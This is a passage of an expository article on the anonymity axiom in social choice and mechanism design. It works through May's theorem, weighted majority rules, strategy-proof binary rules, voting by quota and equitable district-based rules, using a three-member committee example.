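# Anonymity in the characterisation theorems of social choice and mechanism design

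## What anonymity requires

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision, such as an election result or a division of goods. Mechanism design studies procedures for making such decisions when people know their own preferences and may lie about them. In both fields, a rule is anonymous when it makes no difference who reports which preferences. If two voters exchange ballots before the count, an anonymous voting rule still elects the same candidate.

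Anonymity is an assumption in many of the theorems that single out one rule from all possible rules. Majority rule, the median, the uniform rule (a way of dividing a fixed amount) and the Vickrey auction (where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid) each have a theorem of this kind that assumes anonymity or something close to it. Papers that prove these theorems rarely discuss the condition much. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) calls it a "mild fairness (or symmetry) condition", and Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2020) observe in *Equitable Voting Rules* that it has gone largely unquestioned for majority rule.

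### Rules and the conditions on them

Suppose a committee of three, Ada, Ben and Cleo, must choose between two sites for a library, the harbour and the park. Each member is an agent, meaning a person or body whose preferences count. An agent can report a preference for the harbour, a preference for the park, or indifference. A profile is a list of reports, one for each agent, so the committee has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible profiles. A rule is a function that assigns an outcome to every profile. Simple majority is the rule under which the site with more supporters wins and equal support gives a tie. A rule is resolute if it never returns a tie.

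A mechanism is a game in which agents send messages that determine the outcome. The members might speak in turn, each having heard the earlier speakers, or bid money for their favourite site. A rule is a mechanism in which the messages are simply preferences. Most of the theorems concern rules. Whether a game that gives everyone the same moves also treats everyone alike in its outcomes is a separate question.

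Theorists compare rules by the axioms they satisfy. An axiom here is a condition on rules rather than a self-evident truth. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, describe it as a property that someone has defended on normative grounds and stated in precise mathematical terms. Besides anonymity, a few axioms come up constantly. A rule is efficient if it never picks an outcome when another feasible outcome would be better for someone and worse for no one. It is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. It is neutral if renaming the alternatives renames the outcome in the same way, so that no alternative has a built-in advantage.

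None of these follows from anonymity. Suppose the committee adopted minority rule, under which the site with fewer supporters wins. This rule is anonymous, since it only counts supporters, and it is also neutral. But it is inefficient, because if all three members want the harbour, they get the park. It is also not strategy-proof. If Ada and Ben want the harbour and Cleo wants the park, the park wins, but Ada can make the harbour win by pretending to prefer the park.

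Anonymity and neutrality are also independent. The rule "the harbour if all three want it, otherwise the park" is anonymous but not neutral, because the harbour needs three votes and the park needs only one. The rule "whatever Ada wants" is neutral but not anonymous. A rule that always follows one fixed agent's preferences, as this one does, is called a dictatorship.

A characterisation theorem proves that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a list of conditions. May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) proves one for majority rule between two alternatives. When no rule satisfies every condition on the list, the result is an impossibility theorem. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves one for rules that turn voters' rankings into a collective ranking. With five or more alternatives and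 an even number of voters, no anonymous rule is both strategy-proof and faithful to every comparison on which all voters agree. A dictatorship satisfies both requirements because it copies one voter's ranking.

### Anonymity for a common outcome

When everybody lives with the same outcome, as in a vote, the definition is short. Write R = (R₁, …, Rₙ) for a profile of n agents and f for the rule. A relabelling is a permutation σ of the agents, and R∘σ is the profile in which agent i submits the report that agent σ(i) submitted in R. The rule is anonymous if

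f(R∘σ) = f(R) for every profile R and every relabelling σ.

Anonymity is equivalent to requiring that the outcome depend only on how many agents make each report. If the outcome depends only on these numbers, relabelling the agents cannot change it, because relabelling leaves the numbers unchanged. Conversely, suppose two profiles have the same number of agents reporting "harbour", the same number reporting "park" and the same number reporting indifference. Then each agent in one profile can be paired with a different agent who makes the same report in the other. This pairing is a relabelling that turns one profile into the other, so anonymity requires the same outcome for both.

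The committee's 27 profiles produce 10 tallies. Two votes for the harbour and one for the park give the same tally whether Ada, Ben or Cleo votes for the park.

Endriss and Schmidtlein propose to measure the strength of an axiom by the share of all conceivable rules that violate it, and by this measure anonymity is a strong axiom. The committee has 2²⁷ resolute rules (about 134 million), one for each way of assigning "harbour" or "park" to the 27 profiles. Only 2¹⁰ (1,024) of them are anonymous. This somewhat overstates the axiom's strength, because nearly all the rules it excludes are arbitrary lists of answers that no committee would consider adopting. Strategy-proofness excludes most of the remaining rules. Basile (2020), in *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice*, showed that with two alternatives and n agents exactly 2ⁿ⁺¹ resolute rules are both anonymous and strategy-proof,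 which gives 16 for a committee of three.

Anonymity removes only the agents' names from the reports. Rank-basedness is a stronger condition, under which the outcome may depend only on how many agents put each alternative in first place, in second place and so on. Suppose three voters rank three alternatives as abc, bca and cab. Each alternative is then first once, second once and third once. The rankings acb, bac and cba produce the same counts, so a rank-based rule must give both profiles the same outcome. An anonymous rule can give them different outcomes because it may depend on pairwise majorities. Two of the three voters put a above b in the first profile, while two of the three put b above a in the second.

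Anonymity can be checked without going through every relabelling, because any permutation is a series of swaps of two agents. To move Ada's report to Ben, Ben's to Cleo and Cleo's to Ada, for example, one swaps the reports of Ada and Ben and then those of Ada and Cleo. If no single swap changes the outcome at any profile, no series of swaps does either. A committee of nine has 362,880 relabellings but only 36 pairs to swap. Many papers therefore define anonymity by swaps, and Ashlagi and Serizawa (2012), in *Characterizing Vickrey allocation rule by anonymity*, point out that the two definitions are equivalent. The condition must hold for every pair, however, because some swaps may leave the outcome unchanged while others alter it. When voters elect representatives by district and the representatives then decide, two voters in the same district can always trade votes without changing the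 outcome, but two voters in different districts sometimes cannot.

### Anonymity for individual shares

Many rules hand each agent something different: hours of work, a room, a bill. Demanding an unchanged outcome would then be absurd, since an agent who reports a different wish should be able to receive a different share. What anonymity requires is that the shares move with the reports. If fᵢ(R) is the share of agent i, the condition reads

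fᵢ(R∘σ) = f_σ(i)(R) for every agent i, profile R and relabelling σ.

An agent who takes over somebody's report takes over that person's share as well.

Suppose the committee also has to divide twelve hours of paid work. Ada would ideally work two hours, Ben four and Cleo ten. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each likes an amount less the further it lies above or below their ideal. *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences* (Thomson 2014) surveys the rules for this problem. One of them, the proportional rule, scales all the ideals by the same factor, here three quarters, and gives Ada one and a half hours, Ben three and Cleo seven and a half. The rule is anonymous, so if Ada and Cleo exchange reports, they also exchange shares, and Ben's share stays the same.

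Another rule lets the members choose in a fixed order, each taking their ideal amount or whatever is left. With Ada first, Ben second and Cleo last, they receive two, four and six hours. If Ada and Cleo exchange reports, Ada takes ten hours, Ben gets the remaining two, and Cleo, who now asks for only two, gets nothing. Cleo received six hours when she reported ten, but Ada receives ten with the same report, so the rule is not anonymous. Thomson calls it a sequential priority rule and finds its lopsidedness unattractive, but notes that it is efficient and meets many of the other requirements in the literature. Averaging over all six possible orders gives an anonymous rule again. With the original reports, the averages are 1⅓ hours for Ada, 2⅓ for Ben and 8⅓ for Cleo.

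Anonymous rules for shares depend on tallies, as anonymous voting rules do. If everyone but Ada swaps reports among themselves, her share must stay the same, so it can depend only on her own report and on how many of the others made each report. Because people who swap reports also swap shares, the same function must give Ben's and Cleo's shares. An anonymous rule for shares is therefore a single function, applied to everyone, of a person's own report and the tally of the others' reports.

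### Conditions that resemble anonymity

Non-dictatorship, the weakest condition related to anonymity, requires only that no single agent always gets their way. Every anonymous rule for a committee of two or more meets it, but so do some rules that are not anonymous. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009), a set of lecture slides on May's theorem, uses majority voting in which one person's vote counts twice. Suppose Ada chairs a committee of three and has the double vote. If she alone wants the harbour, the vote is tied at two against two, so she is no dictator. If Ben alone wants it, he loses by three to one, so the rule is not anonymous, because the outcome depends on which member wants the harbour.

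Nothing in the text of such a rule need mention Ada. Bylaws say "the chair", and a different person may hold the post next year. Bartholdi and colleagues handle this by separating roles from the people who fill them. A rule is anonymous exactly when every way of assigning people to roles gives the same result for the same people with the same preferences. "The chair has two votes" fails that test even though it contains no names. (Their own interest is in a weaker condition, under which all voters have equivalent roles although some swaps of votes still matter.)

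Equal treatment of equals requires that agents who report the same preferences receive the same share, or shares they find equally good. For individual shares, it follows from anonymity. If Ada and Ben make identical reports, swapping them leaves the profile unchanged, but anonymity requires their shares to swap too, so the shares must be the same. *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (2020) calls this property symmetry and notes that anonymity implies it but that it does not imply anonymity.

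Equal treatment of equals does not imply anonymity. Suppose Ada and Ben share one unit of a divisible good. If their reports match, each gets half; otherwise, Ada gets everything. This rule treats equals equally but is not anonymous. When Ada and Ben exchange two different reports, Ada still gets the whole unit, whereas anonymity would require it to go to Ben. Equal treatment of equals restricts a rule only at profiles where two reports coincide. When reports are numbers, such as valuations in an auction, these profiles may hardly ever occur.

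In a vote everyone receives the same outcome, so every rule satisfies the condition, even a dictatorship. In other settings, a theorem's remaining assumptions can make the condition as strong as anonymity. Thomson reports that it can replace anonymity in the theorem that singles out the uniform rule.

Endriss and Schmidtlein distinguish axioms that concern one profile at a time from axioms that link the outcomes at different profiles. An observer can detect a failure of equal treatment from a single decision, by seeing that two people with identical reports received unequal shares. Detecting the favour to Ada in the example above requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the reports been the other way round.

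### Bundles, welfare and envy

Indivisible goods make anonymity harder to define. Ashlagi and Serizawa define anonymity in bundle as the condition that when two agents swap valuations, they also swap what they receive and what they pay. This implies that agents with the same valuation receive the same bundle. Suppose a government must give its only licence to either Ada or Ben, who both value it at 5. The condition would require both to have the licence or both to go without, so no rule in Ashlagi and Serizawa's setting can satisfy it.

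Ashlagi and Serizawa therefore turn to anonymity in welfare, which requires only that agents who swap valuations also swap net gains (the value of what they receive minus what they pay). The Vickrey auction meets this weaker condition. If Ada values the licence at 7 and Ben at 5, Ada gets it, pays 5 and gains 2. If they swap valuations, Ben gets it, pays 5 and gains 2. If both value it at 5, a tie-breaking convention gives it to one of them for 5, and neither gains anything. The convention may therefore favour Ada by name without affecting welfare. Ashlagi and Serizawa characterise the Vickrey auction using this condition in place of efficiency. Lotteries are an alternative, since a rule can then give Ada and Ben each a half chance of the licence and vary these chances with their reports, as it could with shares of a divisible good.

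Envy-freeness, the other standard test of fairness for shares, requires that no agent prefer someone else's share to their own. It is logically separate from anonymity in welfare. Ashlagi and Serizawa give a rule for one good and two agents that is anonymous in welfare but not envy-free. The agent with the lower valuation must take the good and pay the other agent's valuation. If Ada values the good at 2 and Ben values it at 5, Ada receives the good, pays 5 and ends up 3 worse off than with nothing. Ben neither receives nor pays anything, so Ada envies him. If they trade valuations, they also trade welfare levels, and Ben suffers the loss of 3.

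Conversely, a rule can be envy-free without being anonymous. Suppose Ada and Ben rent a flat together for 10 a week, with a large room and a small one. The large room is worth 6 more than the small one to Ada and 2 more to Ben. Ada should have it, and neither envies the other as long as she pays between 2 and 6 more than Ben. Suppose the rule always picks the envy-free split of the rent that is best for Ada. She then pays 6 and Ben pays 4. If they exchange reports, Ben gets the large room and pays 8, while Ada pays 2. The person with the stronger preference for the large room therefore pays 6 if that person is Ada and 8 if it is Ben, so the rule is not anonymous.

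*Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) notes that envy-freeness and anonymity are independent in many models. Ashlagi and Serizawa explain that envy-freeness compares the positions of people who know who they are and what they want, while anonymity is a guarantee for somebody who does not yet know one of these things.

### Anonymity and secrecy

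Anonymity in the theorems requires a rule to treat all voters alike, whether or not their votes are secret. A committee that decides by show of hands and simple majority uses an anonymous rule, even though everyone can see how each member voted. If the members vote by secret ballot but the chair casts two votes, the rule is not anonymous. In a passage that Bartholdi and colleagues quote, May wrote that the condition "might well be termed anonymity" and that the more usual label was equality. That label would have caused less confusion with secrecy but more confusion on other points.

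Other parts of the literature use "anonymity" in senses closer to the everyday one. *Unconditional privacy in social choice* uses it as a substitute for full privacy in protocols that let voters work out a collective ranking without a trusted third party. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer 2007) studies settings where nobody verifies identities, so one person can vote under several names. A rule that is anonymous in the theorems' sense offers no protection against this, because it counts reports without identifying which ones came from the same person.

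### Removing the condition

One can find out what anonymity contributes to a theorem by dropping it, keeping the other conditions, and seeing which additional rules satisfy them. Hansen's slides do this for majority rule, dropping May's conditions one at a time and giving a rule that satisfies all the rest. When anonymity is dropped, the example is the double vote. One such rule is enough to prove that anonymity is not redundant, but it shows little about how much anonymity excludes. That requires a description of every rule that satisfies the other conditions but not anonymity.

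How much anonymity excludes varies from one problem to the next. In the division of the twelve hours, efficiency and strategy-proofness without any symmetry condition admit the sequential priority rules, one for each order of the members, and many others. In the sale of licences, strategy-proofness, efficiency and the requirement that nobody be worse off for taking part already leave only the Vickrey auction, so adding anonymity in welfare would exclude nothing further. One can also weaken anonymity, for instance to equal treatment of equals or to non-dictatorship. If the weaker condition still leaves a single rule, the theorem does not need full anonymity.

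## Choosing between two alternatives

For a committee of three choosing between two sites, we can list every rule that meets the usual conditions and count how many anonymity excludes. Simple majority is the natural starting point, since it is the subject of the best-known theorem in this area.

### May's theorem

Write a report for the harbour as 1, a report for the park as −1 and indifference as 0. Write the outcome in the same way, with 0 for a tie. A profile is then a list D = (D₁, …, Dₙ) of these numbers, and a rule f turns each list into 1, 0 or −1. May's theorem has two conditions besides anonymity:

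- Neutrality: f(−D) = −f(D). If every agent switches sides, the outcome switches too, and a tie stays a tie.
- Positive responsiveness: if the harbour wins or ties, and one agent then moves towards the harbour while the others keep their reports, the harbour wins outright. (An agent moves towards the harbour by going from the park to indifference or the harbour, or from indifference to the harbour.)

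The theorem states that simple majority is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. It is easy to check that simple majority meets these conditions, and Hansen's slides give a four-step proof that no other rule does. Let h be the number of agents for the harbour and p the number for the park.

1. By anonymity, the outcome depends only on h and p. (The number of indifferent agents is whatever remains, n − h − p.)
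2. If h = p, the outcome is a tie. Suppose instead that the harbour won. Let every agent switch sides. By neutrality the park now wins. But h and p have not changed, so by step 1 the harbour must still win, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that the park cannot win.
3. If h is larger than p, the harbour wins. Suppose it leads by one vote, and make one of its supporters indifferent. The counts are now equal, so there is a tie. When that agent goes back to supporting the harbour, positive responsiveness makes the harbour win. The same move takes a lead of one to a lead of two, and so on.
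4. If p is larger than h, the park wins, by step 3 and neutrality.

Anonymity matters most in step 2. Suppose Ada wants the harbour, Ben wants the park and Cleo is indifferent. If Ada and Ben switch sides, neutrality requires the outcome to reverse, while anonymity requires it to stay the same, and only a tie satisfies both. Without anonymity, Ada's vote could count for more than Ben's, so the harbour could win before the switch and the park after it.

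Positive responsiveness is also essential. Fishburn (1973) describes all the rules that remain if one replaces it with the weaker requirement that moving towards a site never hurts that site. By his description, a committee of three has six such rules that are also anonymous and neutral. One always returns a tie. Under the others, a site wins if it has

- all three votes;
- at least two votes and none against;
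- at least one vote and none against;
- at least two votes;
- more votes than the other site.

Only under the last of these, simple majority, can any single agent always break a tie.

### Weights in place of anonymity

Without anonymity, the other two conditions also allow weighted majority rules. Such a rule gives each agent i a positive weight wᵢ and chooses the harbour if the sum of the wᵢDᵢ is positive, the park if it is negative, and neither if it is zero. For any positive weights, the rule is neutral and positively responsive. It is neutral because reversing every report reverses the sign of the sum. It is positively responsive because an agent who moves towards the harbour raises the sum, so a sum of zero or more becomes positive.

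With weights of 5, 1 and 1, Ada gets her way whenever she has a preference, even if Ben and Cleo both oppose her. They decide only when she is indifferent. A pure dictatorship, with weights of 1, 0 and 0, fails positive responsiveness because Ben cannot break the tie when Ada is indifferent. The condition requires only that Ben and Cleo have some influence in such cases.

Fishburn measures an agent's influence by counting the combinations of the other agents' reports (nine in all for a committee of three) at which that agent's report can change the outcome. He expresses each agent's count as a share of the total. All the rules below meet May's conditions, except that the first three violate anonymity.

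| Weights of Ada, Ben and Cleo | If Ben and Cleo both oppose Ada | Shares of influence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | Ada wins | 60, 20, 20 |
| 2, 1, 1 (Ada has a double vote) | Tie | 47, 26, 26 |
| 3, 2, 2 (Ada breaks ties) | Ben and Cleo win | 41, 29, 29 |
| 1, 1, 1 (simple majority) | Ben and Cleo win | 33, 33, 33 |

Fishburn points out that this measure treats all combinations of reports alike and ignores the ability to persuade others. It still shows that the weights are a poor guide to influence, since weights of 100, 1 and 1 give the same rule as 5, 1 and 1.

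There are 45 neutral and positively responsive rules for a committee of three. When two members disagree and the third is indifferent, either may prevail or they may tie, which gives 27 patterns across the three possible pairs. When all three vote and split two against one, the two must win unless the lone member prevails over each of the others separately. In nine of the patterns, one member does prevail over each of the others, and that member may win, tie or lose when voting alone against both. The other 18 patterns allow one rule each, so the total is 18 + 9 × 3 = 45.

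Weighted voting produces 31 of the 45 rules. Under each of the other 14, the order of influence among the members is inconsistent. For example, Ada might prevail over Ben, Ben over Cleo and Cleo over Ada, with the majority deciding when all three vote. No weights can reproduce this, since Ada's weight would have to be larger than Ben's, Ben's larger than Cleo's and Cleo's larger than Ada's. Anonymity excludes 44 of the 45 and leaves simple majority.

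Fishburn also characterises simple majority without anonymity. He requires instead that if the harbour beats the park and one of the harbour's supporters becomes indifferent, the outcome may change to a tie but not to a win for the park. A rule that gives Ada two votes violates this condition. If Ada wants the harbour, Ben wants the park and Cleo is indifferent, the harbour wins, but if Ada becomes indifferent too, the park wins. The condition limits how much the outcome can change when one agent becomes indifferent, and together with neutrality and positive responsiveness it ensures that all votes count equally.

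### Twenty strategy-proof rules

When nobody is indifferent and the rule must be resolute, positive responsiveness amounts to strategy-proofness, as Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2024) remark in *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*. Both require that an extra vote for a site never makes that site lose. If Ada's vote for the harbour could make the park win, she would do better to vote for the park when she wanted the harbour.

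The committee now has 8 profiles and 2⁸ = 256 resolute rules. Exactly 20 are strategy-proof.

| The harbour wins if … | Number of rules | Anonymous | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| (always) | 1 | yes | no |
| (never) | 1 | yes | no |
| at least one member wants it | 1 | yes | no |
| at least two members want it | 1 | yes | yes |
| all three members want it | 1 | yes | no |
| one particular member wants it | 3 | no | yes |
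| either of two particular members wants it | 3 | no | no |
| two particular members both want it | 3 | no | no |
| one particular member wants it, or both others do | 3 | no | no |
| one particular member and at least one other want it | 3 | no | no |

Five of the 20 are anonymous, namely the two constant rules and the quotas of one, two and three votes. Four are neutral, namely the three dictatorships and majority rule, so only majority rule is both. Strategy-proofness and neutrality together allow only majority rule and dictatorship here, so adding non-dictatorship, the weakest condition related to anonymity, is enough to single out majority rule.

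In larger committees, anonymity excludes far more rules. With n agents there are n + 2 anonymous strategy-proof rules: the n quota rules and the two constant rules. For five agents, 7 of the 7,581 strategy-proof rules are anonymous, and for six agents, 8 of 7,828,354 are.

One can describe all these rules by their winning coalitions. A coalition wins for the harbour if the rule chooses the harbour whenever all the coalition's members vote for it. Strategy-proofness requires only that adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Under a neutral rule the same coalitions win for the park, so if the agents split into two camps, exactly one camp is a winning coalition. Moulin proved that every neutral and strategy-proof rule has this form.

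Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou give the example of seven professors choosing between two job candidates. Two full professors have four votes each, two associate professors have two each and three assistant professors have one each, so a candidate needs 8 of the 15 votes to win. The rule has 15 minimal winning coalitions, but there is a simpler way to run it. If the two full professors agree, they decide. If they disagree, the two associate professors decide if they agree. If they also disagree, two of the assistant professors decide if they agree, and otherwise the third assistant professor decides. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou prove that every neutral and strategy-proof rule for two candidates can be run this way, using a list of groups that ends with a single voter and letting the first unanimous group decide.

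Simple majority among three members also has this form. Ada and Ben vote first, and Cleo decides only if they disagree. The members have different roles in this procedure, but the rule is anonymous because the site with two supporters always wins.

### When voters may be indifferent

Many voters are indifferent between the two alternatives, and a resolute rule must choose one even when every voter is. No such rule can be neutral, because swapping the alternatives leaves that profile unchanged, while neutrality would require the winner to change. Strategy-proofness still requires that a winning alternative not lose because an agent's preference shifts in its favour.

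For a committee of three, there are 980 resolute rules of this kind. Only 16 of these rules are anonymous, which agrees with Basile's formula. The total of 980 can be found by arranging the 27 profiles in a 3 × 3 × 3 cube, with one axis for each member. The profiles at which the park wins then form a stack of blocks pushed into a corner, and a formula by the mathematician Percy MacMahon counts these stacks.

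Lahiri and Pramanik (2017), in *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives*, characterise the anonymous strategy-proof rules. Each rule for choosing between alternatives a and b has a default, which wins if at least k agents are indifferent. If fewer are indifferent, a wins if enough of the remaining agents prefer it, and the number required depends on how many remain.

The threshold either stays the same or rises by one with each additional agent who has a preference. Suppose the harbour needs t supporters when m agents have a preference, and one more agent stops being indifferent. If that agent supports the harbour, this must not make the harbour lose, so the new threshold is at most t + 1. If the agent supports the park, this must not make the park lose, so the new threshold is at least t.

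Take k = 3 and let the harbour be the default, so that it wins if all three members are indifferent. With one member who has a preference, that member decides. There are then four rules, which differ in the thresholds for one, two and three members with a preference:

- 1, 1, 1: the harbour wins if anybody supports it.
- 1, 1, 2: majority, with an even split going to the harbour.
- 1, 2, 2: majority, with an even split going to the park.
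- 1, 2, 3: the harbour wins unless somebody opposes it.

There are two rules for k = 2 and one for k = 1, which brings the count to seven with the harbour as the default. There are another seven with the park as the default, and the two constant rules bring the total to 16.

The rules with k below 3 are inefficient. When members cannot be indifferent, every strategy-proof rule that is not constant is efficient, but this fails when they can be. For example, one rule chooses the harbour only if all three members want it. If Ada and Ben want the harbour and Cleo is indifferent, the park wins although nobody prefers the park.

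Lahiri and Pramanik defend such rules by arguing that an efficient rule ignores indifferent voters, which they find undesirable when there are very many. They mention abstainers and Indian voters who choose "none of the above". The argument is stronger for voters who reject both candidates than for voters who would be content with either, because counting contented voters against a proposal harms the people who want it and benefits nobody.

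Larsson and Svensson proved in 2006 that, without anonymity, an efficient strategy-proof rule needs a separate family of winning coalitions for every possible set of agents with a preference, and an alternative that wins when every agent is indifferent. Lahiri and Pramanik extend the description to inefficient rules, though they admit that the general form is not simple. Anonymity reduces all these families to a short list of numbers.

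Indifference also allows a non-manipulable rule to depend on what agents think of sites that are not on offer, if they report it. Basile, Bhaskara Rao and Rao (2024) give a rule of this kind in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives*. Ada decides between the harbour and the park. When she is indifferent, the park wins if she prefers a third site to both, and otherwise the harbour wins. Nobody can gain by lying, because Ada's opinion of the third site matters only when she is indifferent. The choice can therefore differ between two profiles in which every agent ranks the harbour and the park the same way.

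Anonymity does not prevent the choice between two sites from depending on members' opinions of a third. The committee could decide by majority, with an even split going to the harbour, and consult opinions of the third site only if all members are indifferent between the two on offer. Under this rule the outcome depends on how many members submit each full report, and the two counts in the first step of May's proof no longer determine it.

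### Voting by committees and by quota

A group often has to answer several yes-or-no questions at once, such as whether to admit each candidate to a club. *Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) characterises the strategy-proof rules for choosing a set of objects. Under these rules, each object has its own family of winning coalitions, called a committee, and the group chooses the object if the agents who vote for it form one of these coalitions.

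Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo vote on which of three facilities a library will have. Ada's vote alone secures the café, any two votes secure the garden, and the workshop needs the votes of both Ben and Cleo. If Ada votes for the café and the garden, Ben for the garden and the workshop, and Cleo for the café, the library gets the café and the garden.

The theorem assumes that preferences are separable, meaning that adding an object an agent likes makes any set better for that agent, and adding one the agent dislikes makes it worse. An agent who wants a café can then vote for it whether or not the garden is chosen. Barberà and colleagues proved that, for such preferences, voting by committees is the only kind of strategy-proof rule that can select every set of objects.

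Under anonymity, voting by committees becomes voting by quota. If two members can secure the café, relabelling the agents shows that any two can, and larger groups can too because adding members never makes a winning coalition lose. Each committee is then determined by the size of its smallest winning coalition, which may differ from one object to the next. For the library's three facilities, there are 18³ = 5,832 ways of voting by committees and 3³ = 27 ways of voting by quota.

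### How open these rules are to manipulation

Preferences are often not separable. Suppose Ada would most like a café with a garden but would rather have neither than a café alone. Each facility needs two votes, Ben votes for the café, and Cleo votes for neither. If Ada votes honestly, the café passes and the garden fails, so she does better by voting against the café.

Arribillaga and Massó (2017), in *Comparing Voting by Committees According to Their Manipulability*, compare rules when agents may have any preferences. They count rule A as at least as manipulable as rule B if every preference that would let an agent gain by lying under B would also let that agent gain by lying under A. The comparison depends on how many objects each agent can impose or veto alone. The more such objects there are, the fewer outcomes the others can bring about once the agent has voted, and the fewer preferences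 give the agent a reason to lie.

A quota of one would remove the problem in Ada's case, because her honest vote would secure both facilities. Voters with other preferences could still gain by voting dishonestly. If Ada wanted neither facility but preferred both to a café alone, and Ben voted for the café, she would gain by voting for a garden she did not want.

The most manipulable quota rules are those in which every quota lies strictly between one and n, and they are all equally manipulable. The least manipulable are those in which every quota is one or n, so that each agent can impose or veto every object. For the library, deciding every facility by majority is the most manipulable of the 27 quota rules, and eight are the least manipulable.

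Unequal committees do no better, as long as every agent has some influence over every object. Arribillaga and Massó show that a rule is then among the least manipulable only if it meets two conditions. If nobody can veto an object, each agent must be able to impose it alone, and if anybody lacks a veto over it, at least one agent must be able to impose it alone. If some agents could veto the café and others could not, somebody could therefore impose it alone. That person would have to be the only one with a veto, so the others would have no influence over the café. So either everybody has a veto and the quota is n, or nobody does and the quota is one. The least manipulable rules of this kind are therefore anonymous, although anonymity is not among the conditions. A dictatorship over all the objects is less manipulable still, since nobody ever has a reason to lie, but it gives nobody except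 the dictator any influence.

The comparison is coarse because it counts a preference if lying would help under even one combination of the others' votes, however unlikely. For a club of a hundred members, quotas of 2 and 50 therefore rank as equally manipulable, even though situations where a single vote matters, and a lie could help, may be far more common under one quota than under the other.

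## Rules that treat voters alike without full anonymity

A relabelling of the voters is harmless for a rule if it does not change the outcome at any profile. Anonymity requires every relabelling to be harmless. The district-based electoral systems of France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States are not anonymous, yet no voter in them has anything like a chair's double vote. Bartholdi and colleagues propose a condition that such systems can meet but dictatorships cannot. A rule is equitable if, for any two voters v and w, some harmless relabelling sends v to w, possibly moving other voters as well.

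### Nine voters in three counties

Suppose voters 1 to 3 live in one county, 4 to 6 in a second and 7 to 9 in a third. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the three representatives then choose the harbour or the park by majority. This rule is not anonymous, because the outcome can change when two voters exchange votes. If voters 1 to 5 want the harbour and voters 6 to 9 want the park, the harbour carries the first two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 exchange votes, the park carries the second and third counties by two votes to one and wins.

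It is still equitable, however. Swapping voters 1 and 2 never changes the result, because they live in the same county. Voter 1 can also be sent to voter 4 without changing any result, by swapping the whole first county with the whole second. The relabellings that never change the result are those that keep voters from the same county together. There are 6 ways to reorder the counties and 6 ways to reorder the voters inside each, so 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 of the 362,880 relabellings have this property.

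Equity excludes a rule that gives Ada a double vote, because no harmless relabelling sends Ben to Ada. Only three of the 45 neutral and positively responsive rules for a committee of three are equitable. One is simple majority. The other two are the circular rule, in which Ada prevails over Ben, Ben over Cleo and Cleo over Ada, and its mirror image. Moving everyone one place round the circle is harmless, but swapping Ada and Ben is not.

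### Roles and assignments

Bartholdi and colleagues describe equity, like anonymity, in terms of roles and the people assigned to them. Two roles are equivalent if anyone in one could move to the other and the remaining people could be reassigned so that the rule stays exactly the same. They prove that a rule is equitable exactly when all its roles are equivalent. In a hiring committee whose chair decides alone unless indifferent, two ordinary members have equivalent roles, but moving Ada from member to chair changes the rule however the others are reassigned.

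In the county example, the 362,880 ways to assign nine people to nine roles produce only 280 different rules, one for each way of dividing them into three counties of three. Whichever role Ada takes, the other eight people can be assigned so as to produce any of the 280 rules. So if she had to pick a role and an adversary then assigned everybody else, she would have no reason to prefer one role to another.

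Under an anonymous rule, a voter would not care about her own role or anyone else's. With counties, she may care a great deal about other people's roles, because she would rather share a county with people whose votes combine well with hers.

### How few voters can decide

Here a winning coalition must be able to secure whichever of the two sites it chooses. Under majority rule, it needs at least half of the voters. In the county example, four voters are enough, two in each of two counties.

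Further tiers make winning coalitions smaller. Suppose 81 voters form three regions, each with three counties of three towns, and each town has three voters. If majorities decide at every level, a winning coalition needs only two regions, two counties in each region, two towns in each county and two voters in each town, or 16 voters. If the same 81 voters formed nine groups of nine, a winning coalition would need five voters in each of five groups, or 25. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that, among equitable rules of nested majorities, splitting into threes at every level gives the smallest winning coalitions. With n voters, no such rule has a winning coalition smaller than n to the power log₃ 2, which is about n^0.63.

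Other equitable rules have still smaller winning coalitions in large electorates. Suppose 100 professors are in ten departments of ten, and each of ten university-wide committees includes one member of every department. Under cross-committee consensus, if some department and some committee are both unanimous, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. A unanimous department and a unanimous committee cannot disagree, because every department shares a member with every committee. One department and one committee together have 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 members, who can defeat the other 81. In general, the number for n voters is 2√n − 1. For 81 voters this is 17, slightly more than under nested majorities, but for 729 voters it is 53, compared with 64 under nested majorities.

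This arrangement needs a square number of voters. For other numbers, Bartholdi and colleagues seat the voters in a circle and let the longest unbroken run of identical votes win, with majority rule if two runs tie for longest. With 100 voters, a coalition can take ten adjacent seats and then every tenth seat around the rest of the circle. Its opponents cannot form a run longer than nine, so these 19 voters always win.

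No equitable rule can have a winning coalition smaller than √n. The proof takes three steps.

1. Any two winning coalitions share a member, since otherwise they could insist on different sites.
2. A harmless relabelling turns a winning coalition S into another winning coalition. By step 1 the two overlap, so the relabelling sends some member of S to a member of S.
3. Under an equitable rule, exactly one in n of the harmless relabellings sends a given voter v to a given voter w. If S has s members, there are s² ways to choose v and w from S. Together these must account for all the harmless relabellings, so s²/n is at least 1.

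The limit is 10 for a department of 100, and nearly 12,000 for an electorate of 140 million. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that under majority rule, too, a bloc of roughly √n voters usually gets its way if everybody else votes at random. I would not make much of that comparison, because the bloc wins only when the rest are almost evenly divided, whereas the 19 professors win even when all 81 of their colleagues oppose them.

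### Equal roles for pairs and larger groups

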